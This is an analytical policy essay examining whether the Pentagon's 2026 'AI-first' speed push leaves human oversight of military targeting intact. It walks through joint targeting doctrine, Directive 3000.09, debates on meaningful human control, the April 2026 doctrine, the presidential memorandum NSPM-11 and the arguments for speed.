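# Whether Speed-First Military AI Strategies Can Leave Human Oversight of Targeting Intact

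## What does human oversight of targeting consist of?

In targeting, armed forces select what to attack, rank the targets and match a weapon or other response to each. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed for rapid adoption but has not changed Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Can humans keep control over the choice of targets under such an order?

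Most human oversight of targeting happens before a weapon is fired. By the time a pilot releases a bomb, analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and a commander have already made most of the choices.

### One building, from folder to strike

The US military sets out this process in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon has revised the manual since, most recently in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest public version, according to Bloomberg News, which saw the new text. The targeting cycle has six phases, which may overlap and repeat: the commander's aims, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the strike, and an assessment afterwards. Suppose the target is a low building inside the fence of an enemy naval base, and an analyst thinks the enemy keeps missiles in it.

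The joint force commander first sets aims and priorities and decides who may validate and approve targets. The commander decides, for example, whether the campaign should attack the enemy's navy at all, and a program that ranks targets needs that decision as an input.

Analysts then develop the target. They work out how the base supports the fleet, what this building adds and how quickly the enemy could replace it. They also open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal material. The folder must contain evidence of what the building is. In an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, that means evidence that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store that only civilians visit. A person decides what the building is and whether the evidence supports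 that conclusion, though software can now do much of the gathering. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, recently surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ lists automatic target identification and surveillance processing among their tasks. A mistake in target development affects every later step. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Joint Chiefs' warning, printed in bold, that in extreme cases careless target development can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

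Other intelligence agencies may next vet the target by checking the analyst's description of the building against what they know. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterize or that may also have a civilian use, reasoning that vetting everything would strain the agencies and take attention away from the hard cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The April 2026 text predicts that AI will corroborate target data by comparing several collection platforms. Bloomberg News reported that some targeting experts also hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag oddities for a person to look at. The value of such comparisons depends on where the records came from, since databases that copied the same old entry will agree even if it is wrong.

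A board or similar body then validates the target by confirming that striking the building would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force. Staff also check the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites that the law or those orders protect. A program can match coordinates against the list almost instantly, but it finds only what somebody has entered. If the navy turned the missile store into a clinic last spring and nobody recorded the change, the program won't flag the building, so somebody has to judge what people use it for today.

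Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people and property nearby. Computer models were already doing these calculations in 2018, using factors such as the size and hardness of the structure and the angle of the bomb's fall. People supply the assumptions, such as how many civilians are likely to be nearby at a given hour, and interpret the results. Under the doctrine, no casualty estimate alone determines whether a strike goes ahead, and if the concern about civilian harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

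A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. Software can look up a rule, but no formula determines when civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, explains that this takes a moral judgment.

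The building joins many others on a draft list, ranked by priority. Sometimes a line across the list marks how far down the available forces will probably reach. The commander may approve, reject or change the list. Software can rank the entries and draft the summaries. Commanders relied on summaries before AI, too. Under the 2018 doctrine, staff condense each folder into a target brief and then give the commander an overview of the plan.

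Before the strike, planners and aircrew confirm that the building is at the location given in the target folder and is still worth attacking, and they can call off the attack. Software can help them recognise the target and guide the weapon. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, but a person has to ask whether the building ever held missiles.

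### Targets that will not wait

This is deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets. Dynamic targeting is for opportunities that arise during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, such as a mobile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and will be gone in twenty minutes. Staff find the launcher, fix its position, track it, validate it and choose a weapon, engage it, and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept that the file will hold less detail. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval process.

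For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs' remedy is to decide as much as possible in advance. This makes human judgment earlier and more general. For example, someone might decide a week ahead that launchers of a certain type justify a certain risk to bystanders, and the crew then applies that decision to the launcher in front of them.

A quick review is easy enough to defend for a launcher, but much harder to defend for the building on the naval base, which will still be there tomorrow. When the review of a fixed building has to be quick, the reason is probably the commander's timetable or the length of the target list, and a commander can change both.

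### In the loop, on the loop

The software in the example above is a decision support system. It finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide, and it does not fire anything itself. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Specialists still disagree about where that category begins. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* also starts from the lack of an agreed definition.

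Officials more often describe oversight in terms of loops. A human in the loop starts each action, while a human on the loop monitors actions the machine starts and can intervene. The April 2026 doctrine describes having a human in the loop as current practice and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", Bloomberg News reported. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

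Even if that is true of every strike, having a human in the loop establishes only who started an action, not what that person knew. Software might scan 5,000 buildings, put 200 on a ranked list and attach a paragraph of evidence to each. If an officer approves 190 and rejects ten, a human was in the loop for every approval and no autonomous weapon was involved. Yet the officer never looked at the other 4,800 buildings, accepted the order of the list, and read only the evidence that the software had selected. The building on the naval base might be number 40, with a paragraph that cites an old image of missile crates and omits last month's photograph of patients at the door. The officer would have no reason to hesitate.

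Human analysts also shape target lists, and a tired captain may leave out a photograph as easily as a program does. But a commander can ask the captain what she left out and why, and a staff of captains cannot write 200 paragraphs in a morning. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to British doctrine, because campaigners wanted a standard that nominal human approval would not meet. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system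 assessed the legal principles properly. Meanwhile, ministers were promising Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The group objected that this promised too little, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission.

Its 2013 paper therefore listed minimum requirements for each individual attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why this particular object was suggested as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. The group was thinking of armed robots, but its demand for the reason behind a suggestion applies equally to decision support software.

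Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without awareness of what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. From these the group derived four elements of human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information on the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgment with a chance to intervene; and a framework of accountability. The group treated control as a matter of degree. In settings of equal complexity, a commander has less control over a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time, because the weapon is less predictable.

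The 2016 paper also argues that the law requires human judgment on each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are human beings and must verify the objective and call off the attack if circumstances require. If a commander could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single legal judgment would cover hundreds of buildings without anyone judging each one.

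As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, many users dropped the last three words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the resulting readings as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* adopts the critical functions reading, meaning control over the selection and engagement of targets. The choice of reading affects whether the standard covers a program that recommends buildings to attack. Such a program fires nothing, so it falls outside a standard that requires control only over the weapon, but it falls within one that requires control over each attack, because people act on its recommendations.

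*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a fuller theory, adapted from the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had proposed that we control an action, roughly, when the process behind it responds to reasons and is our own. The paper turns this into two necessary conditions for human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who properly understands it and its moral stakes.

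In the building example, the commander wants to destroy missiles and spare patients. If the targeting process keeps the building on its list because of a three-year-old record, after the missiles have gone and the patients have arrived, it responds to neither the commander's reasons nor the facts. It therefore fails on tracking, even if a colonel signs the order. The process also fails on tracing if the colonel does not know that the software uses old records, the engineers assumed that someone would check, and nobody else understood both how the software worked and how it was being used.

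Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also report a disagreement about timing. Roorda holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control through proper planning and choice of means. O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator decide close to the time of each attack. Both sides seem partly right in the case of the clinic. Good planning would probably have caught the error, while a last-minute decision would not have helped an operator who saw the same outdated record. But even careful planning can't account for patients who arrive after it is finished.

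### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US standard is looser. Directive 3000.09, as Bloomberg News describes it, requires a weapon's design to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not require a person to approve every strike. The British government similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomes that phrase as a sign that there is a line to draw, but regrets the lack of detail.

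The argument for such wording is that targeting decisions vary widely. A ship's defensive gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile over open water, whereas planners may have days to study a building in a town. One fixed level of human involvement would either make the gun too slow to work or require too little of the planners. There is also a case for saying "judgment" rather than "control", because nobody controls a shell after it leaves the barrel, and the law requires the commander to make a sound decision beforehand.

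Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the view that "control" is more precise than talk of humans in or on "the loop" and less passive than "judgment", and that it implies humans are responsible for each attack. The group Article 36 prefers "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" suggests human meaning rather than an administrative step, and because it is general, while "appropriate" varies with context. But the group admits that any such adjective stays vague until states spell out its elements.

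That admission seems right insofar as an officer couldn't work out from either phrase alone how long to spend on number 40. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, so a department in a hurry can decide that very little judgment is appropriate. Still, the two standards should require much the same thing for a fixed building, because the argument for flexibility rests on urgent cases such as incoming missiles and fleeing launchers, and a planned target doesn't involve that time pressure.

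### What an effective review needs

In a human review, a person checks a proposed target before anyone uses force. The doctrine and the literature on control suggest four conditions that the review must meet to stop a wrong strike.

The reviewer needs enough time to read the evidence and consider what is missing from it. How much time depends on the target, since a tank in open desert takes less thought than a building in a populated area. The review must also be recent, because information about a place goes out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have a second chance to raise concerns before an engagement, especially when considerable time has passed since the target was validated.

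The reviewer needs at least some evidence that did not come through the system that proposed the target. Otherwise, the review only establishes that the recommendation is consistent with the information behind it. Vetting by other agencies can provide such evidence if a commander asks for it and the agencies are not relying on the same record.

Someone must have real authority to refuse a target. Formally, the commander has it, while lawyers and intelligence agencies can only object. Whether anyone uses that authority depends on the consequences of refusing. The Joint Chiefs caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire target list ineffective. This is sensible military advice, but it also puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to remove a target.

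Finally, oversight requires a person who can be held responsible. Bloomberg News reported that under the April 2026 doctrine, commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish than command responsibility is to assign, because it usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out. Blaming people who lacked these is unfair and hard to sustain before a tribunal. An officer with ten seconds, one paragraph of evidence and no practical way to say no is a poor check on the software and would be hard to hold responsible fairly.

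## What do the written rules require, and have they changed?

Directive 3000.09 has no rule on how long an officer should study a target or what evidence the officer should see. It is a weapons policy, and it assigns most of its duties to the people who design, test, buy and approve weapons. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

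### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, and it defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon itself may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

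The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, without picking out every vehicle, but naming a model of tank is not enough. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if its crew fires it at a column they have seen on a certain road, but autonomous if it searches a district for any tank of a given model, even if a colonel has approved the district, the hour and the model.

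The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to "a human operator", while the 2023 definition refers only to "an operator". This change matters less than it might seem, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The human judgment clause applies to both kinds of weapon. Neither the policy section nor the glossary explains which levels of judgment are "appropriate", so most of the clause's practical content comes from the accompanying duties. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see from the controls what they need to do, what the system will do by itself, and how to switch its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the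 technology and its data sources.

The limit on time and area partly addresses the campaign group Article 36's concern that a weapon becomes less predictable as it operates for longer and over more ground. But the limit depends on what the commander intends. A commander who intends a weapon to search for targets across a province for a week complies with this part of the directive, as long as the weapon stays within those limits.

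The directive does not require a human in the loop. Before it was revised in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text doesn't contain it either. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, was still correcting news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. It added that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has any, but have said that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

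### Testing, senior review and the waiver

The testing requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must put a weapon through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. If the weapon contains AI, they must also check that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Software changes made after the first operational tests must also be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not require achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

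Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, whether the way the weapon picks targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials require proof that the controls, tactics and training allow human judgment and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct bad behavior. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets has to go through both reviews again.

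The exemptions cover all semi-autonomous weapons, weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and certain defensive weapons that a person supervises. These defensive weapons may attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles, not people. The rules would probably apply to some typical systems as follows.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
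|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator has selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Yes | No, because it defends people on board against equipment |
| Jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself | Yes | No, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
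| Laser-guided bomb that an operator steers by hand | No | No |
| Program that attacks computer networks | No | No |
| Program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

Any of the three reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review. The duties to allow for human judgment, to test the weapon and to obtain a legal review appear in other parts of the directive, so they would still apply even with a waiver.

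Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited congressional researchers' finding that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official told campaigners he could not comment on individual weapons. Reporters learned no more later that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

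An empty record of reviews could mean that the review deterred developers, that they designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or that the Pentagon kept its reviews secret. There is some evidence for deterrence. Lawfare reports that some department leaders treated the review under the 2012 version as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 therefore saw the longer revised text, with its flowchart and new working group to advise developers, as helping people who wanted to build such weapons. If they were right, the last revision already made the process easier to get through without removing a requirement.

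### Software that only proposes targets

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This exclusion matters more for the current use of AI than any of the rules on autonomous weapons. The program that scans 5,000 buildings and ranks 200 of them, with the former missile store at number 40, fires nothing, so the exclusion covers it. If an officer approves number 40 and a crew launches a homing missile at it, a person has selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

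Oddly, the directive requires auditable data sources for the missile that strikes a building, but not for the program that proposed the building as a target. Cueing possible targets to an operator is one of the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, so cueing software inside a weapon has to meet the testing requirements. The same software on a server at headquarters probably doesn't. Whether the requirements apply depends largely on what counts as part of a "weapon system", a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary to define.

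The definition of target selection raises a similar difficulty when software identifies a building and an officer accepts it. The usual view is that the officer identified the target "for engagement", because the building was only a suggestion until then. That seems right if the officer examined the evidence and might well have refused, but much less so if the officer approved 190 of 200 suggestions in a morning. The directive classifies the weapon the same way in both cases.

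Specialists disagreed about how to fix these definitions while the Pentagon was supposed to be revising them. Tan, writing in the online journal Just Security in July 2026, called for updating the definitions, not overhauling them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is more ambitious. It argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain, the linked programs that carry a target from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right and change the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match.

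The argument for the broader definition is that a wrong entry on the target list can kill the patients in the clinic as surely as a faulty missile can, so testing only the missile puts the effort in the wrong place. But a kill chain has no clear boundary. Maps, translation tools and weather forecasts all feed into targeting, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every new version of each. They would either delay everything or start signing without reading, which the review is meant to prevent. It would probably make more sense to extend the duties on testing and auditable data to targeting software and keep the senior review for weapons that choose their own targets. Extending those duties would give whoever approves strikes a better list, without requiring human approval for more strikes.

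In the meantime, officers who use targeting software must still follow targeting doctrine and the law of war. The Pentagon also has a set of responsible AI tenets, but they carry less weight than a directive. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office told KJZZ that the document containing them is a memo and "not a department instruction".

### What the law of war requires

The law of war applies whatever tools a commander uses, and Directive 3000.09 repeats this for anyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target, choosing means that reduce civilian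 harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I of 1977 is the treaty that sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts these three duties as binding.

The protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. The United States does this under its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including the semi-autonomous ones exempt from the senior review. Lawyers assess whether forces can use the weapon consistently with domestic and international law. They review each type of weapon rather than each target, so a favorable review of a missile does not determine whether forces may lawfully strike the building on the naval base.

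None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve every strike. They cover what people attack, how much harm they expect and how much care they take. Suppose a commander has good evidence that a weapon can tell tanks from tractors, and sends it for one hour into a stretch of desert that everyone but the enemy left weeks ago. The commander has verified the kind of target, expects almost no civilian harm and has limited the time and place. It is hard to see which rule would also require someone to approve the strike on each tank. Likewise, with older weapons such as homing missiles, nobody approves the final turn toward the target.

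Some lawyers reply that the rules make sense only if a person applies them to each attack, which is also how the group Article 36 reads the protocol. Proportionality makes this argument more persuasive, because judging whether harm would be excessive requires someone to compare the target's value with the danger to people nearby, and both can change within an hour. A commander who doesn't yet know which targets the weapon will find can make that comparison only for typical cases. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

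The reply is convincing for towns, where a typical case is a poor guide to a particular street, but less so for the desert or the open sea. So the law probably requires something close to individual human judgment in many of the places where people now fight, but that requirement comes from the facts of each case rather than from a general rule about approval.

When software proposes targets, a person already approves each strike, so the legal question is instead whether that person and their staff took feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law requires less checking when there is less time. Few would blame a crew chasing a mobile launcher for not consulting a second intelligence agency. But it is hard to claim that nobody could feasibly have looked for last month's photograph of the building on the naval base, where only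 the commander's timetable causes the haste. No treaty sets a minimum review time. A ten-second approval can be lawful if analysts did careful and recent work beforehand, and a court would need the records of that work to decide whether it was.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine covers the whole process by which US forces choose targets, including the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The Pentagon approved a new version without announcing it in April 2026, the first update since September 2024. Bloomberg News saw the document and reported on it in June. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the changes "significant" and highlighted a new chapter on AI and more attention to civilian harm mitigation, which means mapping civilians around a target and proposing less harmful options.

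The AI passages are about the future. They predict systems in which AI initiates actions, and state that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg called this the Pentagon's most explicit sign yet of a focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions.

That description is defensible, but it makes the text sound more definite than it is. The sentence about complete autonomy is a forecast qualified by "may", and the "actions" that AI might initiate could include pointing a satellite or adding a building to a draft list as well as releasing a weapon. Directive 3000.09 has allowed autonomous weapons since 2012, subject to review, so the Pentagon didn't need new doctrine to permit them. The April text does add an official expectation that machines will one day initiate actions. Officers learn their profession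 from joint doctrine, so this gives planners a reason to ask for such machines now. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has also said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, the news agency AP reported, though he added that people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

The same document warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. The document also says that relying exclusively on AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but according to Bloomberg it doesn't supply them. It also predicts that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and raise the tempo of operations. An officer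 with 200 buildings to review is therefore warned not to trust the software too much, but told to expect less time to check its output. No public document limits the number of targets per reviewer, though other passages or classified orders might.

The April text has less legal authority than the directive. The directive binds the whole Department of Defense, while commanders may depart from joint doctrine only if they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. The department also requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine on autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive. The April text therefore can't exempt a weapon from senior review.

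### The presidential memorandum and the overdue update

Two months later, on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, which the White House published as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. The Pentagon had kept the 2012 version for ten years before replacing it. CSIS notes that the directive is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

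The one-sentence instruction leaves the Secretary a lot of freedom. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the memorandum's general policies. One of these requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing to confirm this. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. This definition doesn't require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop, who watches and steps in, could satisfy it.

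The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, and its one reference to "appropriate human oversight" is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. A section on accountability keeps commanders responsible, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. It does not mention the choice of targets abroad. Hegseth could keep, tighten or loosen the human judgment clause, and any of the three could be consistent with the president's order.

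In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations are fairly positive about the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible AI chief at the National Security Agency, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, not trading one for the other. Horowitz, who had left government by then, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy. He writes that the Pentagon was expected to update the directive anyway and that an update makes sense given the pace of the technology. Both points are reasonable, and an AI policy that nobody revisited for a decade would be a poor safeguard. But Horowitz also writes that everything depends on the substance of the update, and he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy.

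The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. News and web searches on 4 December found no new directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one.

The update is most likely late, as government documents often are. The Pentagon might also have issued it without publishing it. The Pentagon released the directive to the public in 2012 and 2023, but the April doctrine stayed out of public view for two months and might have stayed there longer without Bloomberg's reporting. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the rules may be secret even when the directive appears. It ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, again within 90 days. In principle, that policy could cover targeting software that isn't a weapon.

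Some senators would rather put the standard into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that emphasizes human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that one provision would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The provision takes this phrase from the directive, which applies it to designing weapons, and applies it to planning attacks, where the software that ranks buildings is used. This would close a large part of the gap, but it would keep the phrase's main weakness, because the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would look like. When NOTUS reported on the bill, it had not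 reached the Senate floor.

### How far "no announced change" still holds

As of early December 2026, no completed change to the binding policy on autonomy in weapons had been announced, and the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. But the president has announced that a change is coming, and the Pentagon has been under orders since 3 September to replace the directive. A developer who starts work on an autonomous weapon today can't assume that the current review process will still apply when the weapon is ready for fielding.

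The Pentagon has meanwhile changed some of the procedures around the directive. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September to speed up the approval of anti-drone weapons. Officials who approve these weapons must now consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of use. Anyone who turns down a request must send a written explanation to a joint task force, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

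The department stressed that the memo leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged and does not authorize breaking the law. Shooting down drones is also among the easier cases, because the target is usually a machine and the danger can be minutes away. But the memo affects the checks that matter most for these weapons, because a supervised system that protects a staffed base from drones would often be exempt from the senior review. That leaves the testing, safety and legal reviews as the main checks before fielding. Ten days may be enough for lawyers to review a small change to a familiar gun, but for a system with new target recognition software they would have to rely heavily on whatever evidence the developer sends them.

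A reorganization has attracted more attention than the memo. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported the planners' latest deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They include a nominee for commander by 7 January and a first operating capability by October 2027. None of the milestones she lists is a new policy on autonomy. The command will be a powerful sponsor of autonomous weapons inside the Pentagon, but it will have to take them through the same review as anyone else, unless that review changes first.

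The Pentagon changed its targeting manual in ways that its own spokesperson called significant, but it didn't announce the changes. Saying there has been "no announced change" to doctrine is therefore literally true but quite misleading. In May 2026, the latest public edition was from 2018 and was two revisions out of date.

Officials' statements to the press have changed least, and they describe more human control than the rules require. The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions added that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That may well describe current practice accurately. Another official went further, telling NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 itself affirms that people have always been in the loop for autonomous functions. The directive contains no such statement, and it defines an autonomous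 weapon as a machine that selects and engages targets without a human in the loop. If a human is in the loop for every critical decision, that is because the present leadership chooses to work that way, and later leaders could stop without amending the directive.

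## What do the speed-first strategies order?

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth directed every part of the US military to become an "AI-first" force. His six-page memo, "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" (Department of War, 2026), includes the heading "Speed Wins".

Speed can mean how quickly forces get new software or how quickly they act with it. A command could install a new model within a month and still give an officer two days to study a building. But Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to set measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for his seven priority projects, and to make them a focus of its monthly reports. He defined neither term, so cycle time could mean the gap between software updates or the time from spotting a target to hitting it.

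### The case for speed

Much of the case for speed concerns China. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that Georgetown University researchers read thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found the People's Liberation Army testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. In May, the head of the Pentagon's AI office cited estimates that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into the energy and computing behind AI, against tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The comparison leaves out American companies, whose spending on AI infrastructure he put at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone.

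The Navy's planners also argue that in a long war, "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy" (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*). Suppose a new type of enemy drone gets past a ship's recognition software. If a better model arrives the next day, the crew is exposed for a day. But a new model first needs an authorization to operate, the security permission to run on a military network. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer.

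Some targets also leave before a slow process can finish. If staff need half an hour to approve a strike on a launcher that will be gone in twenty minutes, its crew may fire at a city and drive away. Slow work can also be careless. Stanley told Congress that analysts typically watched drone video for sixteen hours a day before Project Maven began to automate the analysis in 2017. Someone in the fifteenth hour can easily miss a launcher or a family standing next to it.

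The argument for speed is strongest against massed drones. In a foreword quoted in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), acting Navy secretary Hung Cao wrote that US naval forces have stopped hundreds of drones and missiles launched at them by Iran and its proxies this year. If 100 drones reach a base within ten minutes, the defenders have six seconds for each. An officer who read a paragraph of evidence about every drone would let most of them through. Stanley adds that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". The alternative is a large number of cheap interceptors, probably more than the defenders could steer one by one.

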